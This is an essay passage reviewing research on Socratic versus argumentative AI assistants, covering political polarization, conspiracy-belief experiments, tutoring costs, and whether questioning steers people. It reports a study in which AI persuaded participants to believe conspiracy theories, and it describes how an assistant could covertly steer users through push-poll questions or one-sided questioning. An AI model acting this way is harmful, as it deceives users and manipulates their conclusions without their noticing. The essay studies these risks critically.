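A chatbot can argue and ask questions in the same message. *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) tested whether a chatbot's manner of arguing matters when it opposes people's strongest views. Across two experiments, 1,035 US adults rated their position on the war in Ukraine, the budget deficit, gun regulation and energy policy, then wrote a few sentences about the issue on which they were most extreme. GPT-4o-mini replied with counterarguments.

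One version of the chatbot argued firmly and directly. Another also argued, but it acknowledged the participant's view, hedged its claims, and ended each message with active listening, such as a paraphrase or a question. A control group talked to the chatbot about firefighters. The first experiment also had a version that was receptive to other views but did not use active listening.

Compared with the firefighter chat, the firm chatbot reduced the extremity of people's positions by 0.28 SD and the listening chatbot by 0.27 SD. These figures combine two experiments, and the differences between the groups were not significant in the first experiment alone. The two chatbots' similar effects suggest that the counterarguments changed positions and that the questions around them added little.

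The questions and the receptive tone did change how participants felt. Compared with people who had talked to the firm chatbot, those who had talked to the listening one felt warmer towards other people who disagreed with them, were readier to admit the limits of their own knowledge, and were more willing to talk to opponents in future. Part of this difference may be damage done by the firm chatbot. In the first experiment, participants who had talked to a version that was receptive but did not use active listening felt no warmer towards their opponents than the firefighter group did, but considerably warmer than the group that had talked to the firm version.

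Hruschka and Appel did not test questions without arguments, so their experiments provide little evidence about a purely Socratic assistant. They do show how much people's views can moderate without any political conversation. On a scale from 0 (the exact middle) to 5 (either extreme), average extremity across all participants fell by 0.55 points in the first experiment and 0.63 in the second. A rough calculation from the reported effects suggests that the control group, which discussed only firefighters, became 0.3 to 0.4 points less extreme. The researchers had picked the issue on which each person gave the most extreme answer, and people who give an unusually extreme answer tend to give a milder one the second time. A city that questioned its most extreme residents without a control group could overestimate its chatbot's effect by roughly a factor of two.

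### Adding arguments and drafting agreement

Some assistants work on a group's discussion rather than one person's reasoning. ArgumentBot joins a group chat and adds arguments that nobody has mentioned. Its developers tested it in two preregistered experiments. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports that groups with the bot discussed a wider range of arguments, even when participants knew that it was an AI.

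This is a group version of surfacing considerations. If everyone discussing the road charge works office hours, the bot might bring up a cleaner who drives in at four in the morning. But hearing a wider range of arguments doesn't mean that people weigh them.

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine has a third role. It drafts a statement that a divided group might accept, rather than questioning people or adding arguments. *AI Mediation for Deliberation*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes how the system generates many possible group statements, predicts how each participant would rank them, and holds a simulated election to choose the winner. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and it took seconds rather than minutes to produce them.

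A common objection is that this isn't deliberation. People who deliberate give each other reasons, and some change their minds. A group can endorse a well-written statement without either happening. Enríquez and colleagues distinguish AI that discovers consensus among positions people have written themselves from AI that generates consensus statements. They think the second kind risks replacing human deliberation. They also cite evidence that summaries written by LLMs underrepresent minority views and depend on the order in which the model reads the contributions. The group's agreed statement might leave out a resident's unusual objection to the road charge.

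The objection is strongest when the statement ends the process. *Beyond Moderation* describes a procedure called Dynamic Deliberation, in which an AI also writes consensus statements, but participants vote on them repeatedly during the discussion. A bad draft can then be useful, because somebody has to explain what is wrong with it. The draft becomes a kind of scaffold if people argue with it rather than just click "agree".

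### When moderation is a good outcome

A drop in extremity would be a loss on some issues, but researchers often report it as a clear improvement. Hruschka and Appel point out that when one side holds racist, sexist or homophobic views, moving everyone closer together is not a reasonable aim. Polarisation can also increase because a marginalised group has begun to demand equal rights. Hruschka and Appel chose issues, such as the federal budget, on which they thought both extremes would benefit from some movement.

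Even on such issues, the middle may be the worst choice. If one party wants a road charge of £15 and the other wants none, a charge of £5 might raise costs for shift workers without reducing traffic. People can also come to agree on a position away from the middle. Pei and colleagues report that participants who saw a chart of other people's opinions on using the military against peaceful protests moved towards a consensus that the state should protect the protests.

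Moderation can also favour one side without anyone intending it. Suppose 70 residents strongly oppose the charge (−5 on a scale from −5 to +5) and 30 strongly support it (+5). An assistant questions them all in the same way, and each moves two points towards the middle. The average shifts from −2 to −1.2, towards the smaller group's view. Something like this may have happened in the gun experiment, since Pei and colleagues describe the dialogue as helping participants to consider minority viewpoints. Reporting only the reduction in extremity would hide this shift in the average.

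AI advocacy can also be used to moderate opinions. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* describes a chatbot instructed to move people towards the midpoint of a seven-point scale, using fact-checked arguments that it could tailor to their starting position. In an experiment with 811 people, it reduced polarisation over US support for Ukraine by about 20 percentage points, and the effect was still significant a month later. A developer who wants to moderate opinions doesn't need Socratic questions and could use open persuasion, which has a good record of lasting results.

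People may not need to moderate their views to get along with each other. In the experiments by Argyle and colleagues, participants moved closer to their opponents on policy but mostly did not respect them more. The exception was the two conversational methods on the schools issue, where tolerance was one of the AI's arguments. Enríquez and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, also led by Argyle, in which an AI that suggested politer wording improved mutual understanding between partisans without changing their policy views.

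The best defence of moderation is that it may be a sign of better reasoning. Someone who supports a narrower ban after considering, for the first time, the hunter with a history of depression has probably improved her opinion. But the same movement on the slider could have two other causes. The questions may only have shaken her confidence, as a series of questions from any patient stranger might. Or she may have moved towards the middle because that seemed the polite or reasonable way to end a conversation with a neutral machine.

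These explanations make different predictions, which researchers could test with some extra measures.

| What researchers could do | If people reasoned better | If they lost confidence | If the middle attracted them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure confidence before and after | It may rise or fall | It falls | It stays about the same |
| Ask people to state the other side's case | They do it better than before | Little change | Little change |
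| Move the middle of the scale | They still choose the same policy | Their answers become less consistent | They choose the new middle |
| Include people with sound reasons for an extreme view | Most keep their view | They soften it | They soften it |

The middle of the scale is easy to move for the road charge. Half the residents could choose an amount between £0 and £10, and the other half between £0 and £30. People with a considered opinion that £5 is right would choose £5 on either scale. If the questioned residents ended up near £5 in the first group and £15 in the second, the moderation would be coming from the slider.

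The last test in the table is harder, because researchers would have to decide which extreme views rest on sound reasons. They could avoid the most disputed cases by using factual questions that have become political, where one end of the scale is close to the truth. Questioning that improves reasoning should move people towards that end and not move those already there. It should also make some people more extreme. For example, a resident with no opinion of the road charge may look into it carefully and come to oppose it strongly, but a measure of distance from the middle would count that change as a failure.

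The evidence does not settle which explanation is right. The text analysis in *Beyond argumentation* supports the explanation that people reasoned better, because people who had merely lost confidence would have little reason to bring in new perspectives. The donations count against a pull to the middle of the scale, since a tendency to pick the middle of a slider would not lead someone to give money to the other side. But the effects were strongest among people who were already unsure of their views, as one would expect if the questions mainly unsettled them.

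Hruschka and Appel asked participants whether they were open to information that might change their minds, which is close to a measure of lower confidence. The listening chatbot raised this openness more than the firm one did, but both reduced extremity by the same amount, so openness probably does not explain all of the moderation. The AI in their experiments also supplied counterarguments, and people who change their minds because of an argument may reason quite differently from those who do so because of a question.

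Researchers could also compare an assistant's influence with that of a process people already trust. The Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* presents DeliberationBench, which uses deliberative polls for this comparison. In these polls, citizens discuss an issue at length before giving their opinions. If a Socratic assistant moved people's views in the same direction as such a discussion, its effect would be easier to defend than a shift towards the middle of a slider.

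## Costs in helpfulness, time and user preference

Whether people should use a Socratic assistant depends partly on what they give up. Premise 5 is that the loss of help is worth bearing. That loss can take four forms: answering the assistant's questions takes time and effort, users may like the assistant less, someone who only wants an answer may not get one, and a false belief may persist because the assistant withheld relevant information.

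These drawbacks do not always occur together. A student can find a tutor's questions irritating and still get all the help she wanted. A man who believes that vaccines contain microchips may enjoy a long conversation about them without changing his mind.

### Time, effort and satisfaction

*AI-mediated instructional guidance* (Degen, 2026), a German study of 65 students, compared two chatbots that helped with writing a research question. The Socratic one asked guiding questions and prompted students to clarify, justify and revise their drafts. The other, which had no teaching instructions, answered directly and suggested or reformulated research questions.

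Students reported significantly more reflection and independent thinking with the Socratic chatbot, while the ordinary one did better on speed and immediate usefulness. Two raters scored the research questions, which improved in both groups, with no detectable difference between the groups. In interviews, students described some initial irritation with the Socratic chatbot but also came to see it as a partner in reflection.

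The Socratic group put in more effort and reported more reflection, but apparently did not produce better research questions. The study was quasi-experimental, and with two groups of equal size it would usually miss a difference smaller than about half a standard deviation. The reports of reflection are weak evidence of a benefit, because students who have just answered questions about their reasons will naturally say that they reflected.

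Nahar (2025) held a focus group with 14 final-year business students who had received Socratic feedback from a chatbot on their coursework drafts. They found it useful and said it engaged them more deeply than other chatbots' straightforward answers, though they preferred feedback from their tutors. In Blasco and Charisi's larger trial, however, more students rated the Socratic chatbot as less helpful.

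Lee, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWSIM*, collected 705 conversations between people and AI assistants. In one part of the study, 67 people each worked on three competition maths problems, with a different style of help for each:

- The Socratic assistant asked one question or gave one hint at a time, in no more than three short sentences. Its instructions told it not to give a complete explanation even if the user asked for one.
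- The comprehensive assistant explained the whole solution and related ideas, in up to ten sentences per reply.
- The adaptive assistant estimated the user's level at every turn. It gave beginners one clear explanation before asking them anything.

Lee and colleagues collected these conversations to check a computer simulation of users, and they do not report how people rated each style. They do mention that the top-ranked style changed with the user's level of knowledge, which is a reason not to question everybody in the same way. Averaged over the three styles, beginners fared worst, needing about 13 exchanges per problem and rating the conversation 4.2 out of 10, while advanced users needed about six and rated it 6.1. If questioning adds to the time a problem takes, it may burden beginners the most.

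Long answers can waste time too, because a direct answer is only quick if the user understands it. When Lee and colleagues simulated beginners talking to nine LLMs, 65% of the explanations of individual concepts were wasted, either because the beginner lacked the background (37%) or because there was too much to take in at once (28%). The exact figure depends on the simulation's rules, which assume that beginners struggle in these ways.

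### How training on ratings could favour direct answers

User preferences also influence how developers build chatbots. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare replies to the same message and choose the better one. The developer trains a "reward model" to predict those choices, then adjusts the chatbot so its replies score highly. Someone who rates a reply right after reading it can see whether it answers the question, but not how the user does in an exam the following week.

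Suppose a pupil asks a chatbot to factor x² + 5x + 6. The chatbot could give the answer, (x + 2)(x + 3), with the working, or it could ask the pupil which two numbers multiply to 6 and add up to 5. If 70% of raters prefer the full answer, the usual statistical model of such choices gives it a reward about 0.85 higher than the question's, since ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85.

In the ideal case, training then multiplies the odds of the full answer by e^(0.85/β), where β sets how closely the chatbot must stick to its earlier behaviour. A chatbot that began by giving each reply half the time would, after training, give the full answer 70% of the time if β were 1 and about 99% if β were 0.2. Training can therefore almost eliminate a kind of reply that 30% of raters preferred.

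Developers can avoid this by telling raters to reward good teaching, collecting ratings after whole conversations, or rewarding the chatbot for what users learn. Lee and colleagues suggest that their simulated learners could provide the last kind of reward, but leave this to future work.

Lee and colleagues also state that RLHF encourages comprehensive answers in a single message, but they do not test this. Their data support the narrower claim that ratings are a poor guide to learning. Among 123 people who took maths tests before and after their conversations, those who rated the conversations higher tended to learn less (a correlation of −0.27). The correlation was strongest among people with intermediate knowledge (−0.36) and close to zero among advanced users, so advanced users having little left to learn does not explain the result.

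A developer who trained a maths tutor on such ratings could therefore make it a worse teacher. But the correlation does not show that people preferred being given answers to being asked questions, since they may have rated the conversations for their tone, clarity or length. A direct test would be to train one copy of a model on immediate ratings and another on later test scores, then count how often each copy asks a question before it gives the solution.

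Ratings also leave out people who stop using an assistant. Students can turn off most commercial learning modes, so developers' usage records could show how often and when they do. A student who leaves the mode in the middle of a hard problem has probably given up on the assistant's questions, while one who leaves after solving several problems may no longer need them.

### Evidence against conspiracy beliefs

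The best evidence about what people lose when an AI withholds its knowledge comes from experiments on conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand published the original experiments in *Science* in 2024. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. An AI summarised the belief in one statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed the belief with GPT-4, which responded to their specific reasons with counterevidence. Afterwards, they rated the statement again.

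*Why AI is better than humans at talking people out of their conspiracy theory beliefs* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) reports that the average conversation with the AI took less than eight and a half minutes. According to a version of the article in The Star (2024), belief fell by 21% on average, compared with 1% among people who chatted with the AI about something else, and 27% of participants became uncertain about their theory. The effect lasted at least two months. Gordon Pennycook, one of the researchers, thought the AI might have succeeded where earlier corrections failed because it could tailor its replies to each person's belief, according to Semafor.

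In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed one feature of the conversations at a time to find out what made them work. The first experiment had 1,290 participants, all of whom thought their theory was at least as likely to be true as false.

| What the researchers did | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Told the AI to persuade, with evidence (the original method) | 10.9 |
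| Told the AI to inform and not to persuade | 11.6 |
| Told the AI to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the last change, removing evidence, clearly weakened the effect. The AI still said the theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. The experiment could detect only large differences, of six or seven points, so smaller ones may exist among the versions that used evidence.

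The second row matters most for Socratic assistants. An AI instructed only to inform people, but which still gave them relevant facts and counterarguments, worked about as well as one that tried to persuade them. People therefore seem to lose little because a strictly Socratic assistant doesn't try to persuade them, but a lot because it also doesn't give them evidence.

A second experiment, with 903 participants and the newer GPT-5.2, tested whether a conversation was necessary. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation, by 11.8 after a single message tailored to the participant's reasons, and by 1.4 in a control group that discussed something else. Of the people who had started the task, 5.1% dropped out of the conversation group, compared with 0.8% of those who only had to read a message. An assistant that gives evidence can therefore achieve most of the reduction in belief with one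 reply, which a questioning assistant cannot do because it has to wait for the user's answers.

Other experiments have found similar effects, including the ADL's trial on antisemitic theories, which used a different company's model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin et al., 2025) found in an experiment with 955 participants that the effect did not depend on knowing that the debunker was an AI. The evidence seems to matter more than any special respect for AI, although *Just the Facts* found somewhat larger effects among people who trusted AI more.

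### The case for advocacy

In two large studies, Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI persuasion on British policy issues, and Lin and colleagues tested it on elections in the US, Canada and Poland. Both found that AI persuades mainly through facts and arguments. In *Language models are persuasive* (2025), the psychologist Tom Stafford considers this good news, because it means that people change their minds for roughly the right kind of reason and that no secret form of words can control them.

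Stafford compares AI to books. Books are persuasive because they contain facts and arguments, and people have been able to fill them with lies for thousands of years. A voter who hears one side from a chatbot will usually hear the other side from somebody else. He expects people to stop trusting chatbots that often lie, which would make those chatbots less persuasive. So he thinks that in the long run, whoever has the facts on their side has the advantage.

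On this view, an assistant that refuses to argue deprives people of something useful. Someone might believe the moon landing was faked because the flag seemed to wave in a vacuum. An assistant can tell him in one sentence that a rod along the top held the flag out. Questions alone might never lead him to the rod, since he can't work out from his own beliefs how NASA built the flag.

But AI can also argue for falsehoods. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports four studies in which participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked with an AI randomly assigned to argue for or against it. The AI could persuade people in either direction. It later corrected its false claims in a second conversation with the participants it had deceived, but nobody arranges such a conversation outside an experiment.

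Stafford recognises this danger. He worries about an arms race in which each side finds or invents facts to suit itself, and notes that the more persuasive models in Hackenburg and colleagues' study tended to be less accurate. He answers that people will learn to distrust unreliable models, but to do that they have to notice the errors, and participants in the debate experiments were poor at that. Journalists and researchers may notice over time, but by then people will already have had many conversations with these models.

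The benefit of advocacy depends on how often the assistant is right. Suppose its arguments move people ten points towards whatever it argues for. If it is right in nine disputes out of ten, it moves people eight points towards the truth on average. If it is right in only half of them, the average shift towards the truth is zero.

Conspiracy theories are an unusually favourable case for AI advocacy, because most of the popular ones are false and researchers have collected the evidence against them. A model can be very reliable about the moon landing but much less reliable about how a new tax would affect employment.

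### Replacing the arguments with questions

*Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks to diminish conspiracy theory beliefs* (Meyer, Enders and colleagues, 2024) tested a chatbot that asked questions and gave no counterevidence. Street epistemology means discussing with people why they believe something and how reliable their reasons are, without debating the belief itself. The chatbot asked participants why they believed a conspiracy theory, then discussed their reservations about it. Other participants thought about their reasons or their reservations without a chatbot.

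Participants had rated their agreement with the theory between 6 and 9 on a 0-to-10 scale, so they presumably had some doubts already. Belief fell significantly in every group, and the chatbot did no better than the simple reflection tasks. The chatbot's questions may have helped, but a card with the question "What reservations do you have?" might have worked just as well.

Another group reflected on their reservations about a claim unrelated to conspiracies, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism. Their belief in that claim fell by about as much. Meyer and colleagues conclude that reflection could weaken true beliefs as well as false ones, at least at first.

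An assistant that only asks questions has a serious problem if its questions weaken every belief equally, because they then don't help people tell true beliefs from false ones. If the questions lower people's confidence by five points whether or not they are right, that is a five-point improvement among people with false conspiracy beliefs. But among people who bring it ordinary beliefs, 80% of which are true, confidence moves three points in the wrong direction on average. Some of those people may have been too confident in a true belief and would benefit from a little doubt.

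Meyer and colleagues also found no effect among the people most inclined to see conspiracies everywhere, and thought that reflection might even strengthen their beliefs. But in *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues found that evidence reduced belief even among those who were most certain of their theory. These results aren't a fair comparison of questions and evidence, because the studies measured different things and neither tested both a chatbot that argued and one that only asked questions.

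An AI has few facts to use against conspiracy theories about very recent events. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran experiments on such theories within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Conversations with an AI still lowered belief by about seven points more than chats about something else, and by about six points more than a fixed list of the known facts.

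After the attack on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, the AI relied less on evidence than with older theories. It more often urged caution, pointed people to credible sources and asked open questions, such as what evidence would support or challenge their suspicions. Questions may be most useful when nobody knows the answer yet. But the AI used them alongside arguments and had instructions to reduce the participant's belief, so the experiments cannot show what effect the questions had on their own.

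A direct comparison would randomly assign people to an AI that gave evidence, one that asked questions, or one that did both. It would include people with true beliefs as well as people with false ones. The best assistant would be the one that made people more confident in true claims and less confident in false ones, not the one that lowered belief most.

### A dangerous drug combination and a tax proposal

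A man who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, hurts his back and asks an assistant whether he can take ibuprofen. A good reply is: "Don't take it unless your doctor has agreed, because ibuprofen and warfarin together can cause serious bleeding. A pharmacist can suggest a safer painkiller. Have you already taken any?"

The assistant asks the question at the end because a man who has already taken ibuprofen may need different advice, so the question isn't Socratic. A Socratic assistant might ask, "What do you know about how these drugs affect bleeding?" He probably knows nothing about it, which is why he asked. That question has all four costs: he spends time on it while his back hurts, finds it annoying, doesn't get the answer he needs, and may conclude that a painkiller sold without a prescription must be safe.

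Almost no benefit offsets these costs. He isn't trying to learn pharmacology, and relying on an expert for a fact like this does not make him less autonomous in any way he would care about. If he replies that his brother takes both drugs and is fine, the assistant should argue with him. It could explain that many people who take the combination do not bleed, but those who do can die. This is advocacy, but it is easy to defend because the evidence is strong, the harm could be permanent, and he can check the advice with a pharmacist.

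Suppose a voter asks an assistant whether to support raising her city's sales tax by half a percentage point to pay for schools. The vote is three weeks away, and reasonable people disagree about the increase. If the assistant doesn't tell her how to vote, she loses little and may gain a view she can explain and defend.

But her decision also depends on facts. Suppose she believes the tax will apply to food, when the proposal exempts it. An assistant that asked only what she values and why could help her build a careful, consistent case against the tax based on that mistake. The assistant should tell her about the exemption straight away. It should also tell her that someone who spends $20,000 a year on taxable goods would pay about $100 more, and that poorer households usually spend a larger share of their income on such goods.

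It is harder to say whether the money would improve the schools, but the assistant could describe what happened in similar cities and how much experts disagree. Whether better schools would justify a tax that falls more heavily on the poor is partly a question of values. Here it makes sense to ask the user to work out something the assistant cannot look up, such as how much the schools would have to improve for her to think the tax was fair.

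How much withholding harms the voter therefore depends on what the assistant withholds. She loses little without its verdict on the tax, but she might vote differently if she knew about the exemption. A verdict may still contain useful information if the assistant has weighed evidence that she has no time to read. She could reasonably ask for its opinion, as she might ask a friend who works in public finance.

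### Mixed designs

Socratic assistants can reduce these drawbacks by combining questions with answers. In the simplest version, the user makes an attempt and the assistant then gives the answer. For example, a pupil tries to factor an expression, then compares the attempt with the solution. This limits the extra time and ensures that every user gets the answer.

Tests of several versions of this design have had mixed results. In some experiments, deciding first protected people from bad advice but made them like the system less. Deciding first did not protect people in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, and having to read alone first did not clearly help Fischer and colleagues' students. An attempt is probably most useful when the assistant then explains what was wrong with it, because an unrelated solution gives the user little to compare with a wrong guess.

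An assistant could also ask questions by default and answer on request. This serves people who know what they want, including the man with the sore back. But students who want to copy a solution will ask for it, as they did with the ordinary chatbot in the Turkish trial. CoMeT, the programming tutor, limits such copying by revealing one small decision at a time, though its developers did not test what users could do on their own afterwards.

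Answering only on request doesn't correct false beliefs that the user has no reason to doubt. A voter who is sure that a tax applies to food won't ask whether it does. An assistant that answers on request therefore needs a rule for correcting important factual errors it notices, even when the user hasn't asked. The rule would have to require good evidence, or the assistant would keep interrupting people to correct claims that are in dispute.

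User-chosen modes have the same weakness, and they depend on people knowing in advance which kind of help they need. But a choice respects a student's purposes better than a fixed rule, since she can sensibly want questions for algebra and a quick answer about a train. The tutoring trials assigned people to a kind of help and did not test the effect of letting them choose. Researchers could test this by offering a learning mode to a random half of a class and comparing the exam results of the two halves, including students who were offered the mode but never used it. Comparing only users with non-users would mostly reflect differences in motivation.

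Fading, in which the assistant asks less as the user learns to do without it, would gradually reduce the extra time the assistant takes. CoMeT and the adaptive assistant in Lee and colleagues' study make related adjustments within a single conversation. The trials of questioning tutors did not isolate the effect of withdrawing help over weeks. Fading would be harder on political questions, because the assistant has no score for judging when a voter can manage alone.

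These designs differ in when the user gets an answer. The tax example suggests also varying what the assistant answers, so that it states facts and asks about values. The closest test, a small early experiment by Park and colleagues using questions informed by expert knowledge, had an encouraging result. But somebody still has to decide which claims about a tax count as facts. The man with the sore back should get the answer first under any design.

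## Whether declining to argue is a form of steering

An assistant that states facts and asks about values still has to pick the facts and the questions. Picking them may itself be a way of steering people, even if the assistant never argues for anything. The argument for this has four premises:

1. An assistant that doesn't argue must still choose what to ask, what to raise and what to leave out.
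2. These choices change the conclusions people reach.
3. The assistant's developer can foresee the direction of the change.
4. Foreseeable influence through such choices is steering.

If all four are true, declining to argue is a form of steering. It could still be harmless, or much weaker than advocacy, but developers could not defend a Socratic assistant by claiming it doesn't affect what users conclude.

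### The slave in Plato's *Meno*

The best-known case of someone reaching a conclusion through another person's questions is the geometry lesson in Plato's *Meno*. Socrates wants to show Meno that learning is a kind of remembering, so he questions one of Meno's slaves, who has never studied geometry. He draws a square with two-foot sides and asks how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be.

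1. The slave says that the sides would be twice as long, or four feet. Socrates draws that square and asks how many of the original squares fit into it. The slave counts four, so the area is 16 square feet, which is too big.
2. Socrates gets him to agree that the right length must be more than two feet and less than four. The slave guesses three. But three times three is nine, and the area should be eight.
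3. The slave admits that he doesn't know. Socrates tells Meno that this has done the slave good, because he will now want to find the answer.
4. Socrates fits four of the original squares together into one large square. He asks whether a line from corner to corner cuts each small square in half, and the slave agrees. The four lines enclose a tilted square made of four halves, each with an area of two square feet. Its area is therefore eight, and its side is the diagonal of the original square.

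In modern notation, the diagonal d satisfies d² = 2² + 2² = 8, so it is about 2.83 feet long, a length the slave would probably not have guessed.

Socrates insists that he is only asking questions, but he draws the diagonal himself and introduces it in a question that expects the answer yes. In Benjamin Jowett's translation, eleven of the slave's eighteen replies in the last step simply agree with what Socrates has just said. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Plato: Meno* says that Socrates clearly asks leading questions and eventually shows the slave the answer in the form of a question. The entry puts more weight on Socrates helping the slave work out the reasoning and see that the answer follows from other things he already believed.

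All four premises are true of this lesson. Socrates chose to bring in the diagonal, knew where it would lead, and changed the slave's answer by doing so. Yet he does not obviously wrong the slave, because the slave can count the halves for himself. A misleading line would have given the wrong total, as the guesses of four and three feet did. Someone answering questions about a road charge has no such total to check.

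### Choosing the questions

A push poll is a campaign call disguised as an opinion survey. The caller might ask, "Would you be more or less likely to support the road charge if you knew that the councillor behind it owned shares in the camera company?" The caller never claims that the councillor owns shares, and may not record the answer, because the aim is to make the voter suspect her. An assistant that was only allowed to ask questions could still steer users in this way.

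An assistant could also ask fair questions of only one side. Suppose 50 residents support the charge, with an average rating of 70 out of 100, and 50 oppose it, with an average of 30. If a good Socratic conversation moves people ten points towards the middle, questioning everyone leaves the overall average at 50, but questioning only the supporters lowers it to 45. Each supporter might find the conversation useful, and someone reading the transcripts one at a time would see nothing wrong with them.

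One objection to the first premise is that an assistant doesn't have to make such choices for each user. It could ask everybody the same general questions, such as what their reasons are and what would change their minds, or it could draw its questions at random.

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein discuss a similar problem in *Nudge* (2008), their book on "choice architecture", or how someone arranges the options other people choose from. In their example, a school cafeteria has to put some dishes where pupils see them first, and pupils take more of those dishes. Thaler and Sunstein conclude that no arrangement is neutral, so the cafeteria may as well use its influence to help pupils eat well, provided they can still take whatever they like.

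The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch replied in 2010 that unavoidable influence doesn't excuse deliberate attempts to shape people's choices. A cafeteria that arranges its dishes alphabetically still affects what pupils eat, but nobody chose the arrangement to get them to eat a particular dish. An assistant that draws its questions at random is like the alphabetical cafeteria.

Suppose the assistant has six good questions about the charge, three that tend to weaken support and three that tend to weaken opposition, and asks each resident three of them at random. Two of the 20 possible sets contain only one kind of question, so one resident in ten gets a one-sided set. Across the city, the effects roughly cancel out, and the developer cannot tell in advance which way a particular resident will move. The developer still wrote the six questions and may have left out an important seventh.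 The first premise is therefore true, but a developer can make the choice of questions matter much less.

### Self-persuasion

The main theoretical reason to expect questions to change people's conclusions is self-persuasion, in which people change their beliefs because of reasons they produce themselves. In 1954, the psychologists Irving Janis and Bert King had students take turns giving a short talk from an outline, arguing for a position the researchers had chosen, while other students listened. On two of the three topics, the speakers moved further towards the position than the listeners did. Two years later, King and Janis found that students who had to improvise a speech changed their opinions more than students who read one aloud.

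Greenwald (1969), in *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player*, showed that merely expecting to argue for a position may shift people's opinions towards it. He told 50 students that they would write an essay in favour of either a general or a specialised college education. Before writing anything, they judged whether ten statements on the subject were valid, then gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 20, with high scores favouring specialised education. Students who expected to defend specialised education averaged 12.0, and those who expected to defend general education averaged 9.4.

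Students who expected to defend their own opinion mostly accepted the statements that supported it and rejected the others. Those who expected to argue against their own opinion accepted about as many statements against it as for it. This second assignment seems to have changed students' opinions partly by leading them to judge the statements more fairly. An assistant that asks, "What is the best case against your view?" might do the same, steering people while also improving their reasoning.

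Researchers can change what people think without assigning them a side. Timothy Wilson reports in *Self-Persuasion via Self-Reflection* that when people try to explain why they feel as they do, they often think of reasons that imply a new attitude, and then adopt it. In a 1993 experiment by Wilson and colleagues, students who had explained why they liked or disliked some posters were more likely to take home a humorous one than students who hadn't. A few weeks later, the students who had given reasons were less happy with their choice. A humorous poster is probably easier to justify in words than a painting. Even a question as neutral as "What makes you think so?" may favour whichever view is easiest to put into words.

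In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (May 2026), Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues found much less sign of self-persuasion. Their 527 participants were US Republicans and Democrats, who discussed subjects such as postal voting and oil drilling. Most talked to a chatbot based on GPT-5.1, for a median of 16 minutes. They argued either for or against their own view, and the chatbot took the opposite side. A separate group of 58 wrote an essay for or against their own view without AI.

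In this experiment, advocacy by an AI changed opinions more than self-persuasion, in which people produced the opposing arguments themselves. People who argued for their own view and heard the AI's counterarguments moved 0.20 SD further towards the other side than people who argued against their own view. They also moved 0.43 SD further than people who defended their own view in an essay. Among people who argued against their own view, those who talked to the AI moved no further than those who wrote alone.

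This did not test self-persuasion alone, though, because when participants argued against their own view, the chatbot defended it. Zhu and colleagues suspect that hearing a fluent AI back their real opinion discouraged these participants from reconsidering it. A Socratic assistant would not argue for their opinion. Also, about 17% of the people told to argue against their own view failed to do so.

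Two weeks after the first session, those who had argued against themselves scored slightly higher on a questionnaire about seeing other people's perspectives, a hint of a delayed benefit. But Zhu and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and only ten essay writers were available for comparison. The questionnaire measured a general tendency to take other perspectives, which people can do without changing their opinions.

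The second premise is that the choice of questions affects what people conclude. Most experiments, including those that found more moderate opinions after Socratic dialogue, compare questioning with no questioning, so they don't test this directly. The closest test is Argyle and colleagues' motivational interview, in which the AI chose questions to change people's minds and had at most a small effect. The premise is probably true, but the choice between fair questions may often have an even smaller effect.

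### Who gets credit for the conclusion

An influence can be both weak and hard to notice. *Lecture on Plato's Meno* describes Socrates's method as a new form of verbal persuasion, in which listeners lead themselves to a conclusion they had not expected. People who reach a conclusion this way may see no reason to ask who else influenced it.

Suppose an assistant tells a resident that a proposed road charge would be good for her children's lungs. She knows the argument came from the assistant and can allow for its possible bias. If the assistant instead asks what she notices on the walk to school, she may bring up the exhaust fumes herself. The reason then seems to be her own, so she doesn't think to question the assistant's motives.

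Greenwald lists several possible explanations for the role-playing results that would make this worry more serious, though he did not test them. People may more readily accept arguments they think of as their own. They may tailor an argument to their own beliefs better than anyone else could. And once they agree to argue for a position, they may look mainly for arguments in its favour. An assistant that asked for reasons to support the charge could set off all of these processes without offering any reasons itself.

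In principle, a question could therefore persuade more than a stronger argument. Suppose an argument would move the resident ten points if she trusted it, but she suspects the assistant of bias and discounts it by half, so it moves her only five. A question that prompts her to think of a weaker reason, worth six points, would move her further because she doesn't discount her own reasons.

There is little evidence for such a discount. Costello and colleagues found that warning people that the AI would try to change their minds did not clearly weaken the AI's effect on their conspiracy beliefs. In the experiments by Argyle's and Zhu's teams, open argument persuaded people at least as well as methods that got them to supply the reasons themselves. These results give little support to the idea that questions persuade better than open argument.

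These results don't remove the worry that an assistant's influence is less visible when it asks questions than when it argues. A resident who knows that an assistant has argued for the charge can look for the case against it, but she has less reason to look if she thinks she worked everything out herself. Enríquez's participants felt as much in control of their views after Socratic questions as after other tasks, but that feeling doesn't show where their reasons came from. Researchers could learn more by asking users afterwards which reasons were their own and which came from the assistant, then comparing their answers with the transcripts.

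### Non-directive therapy

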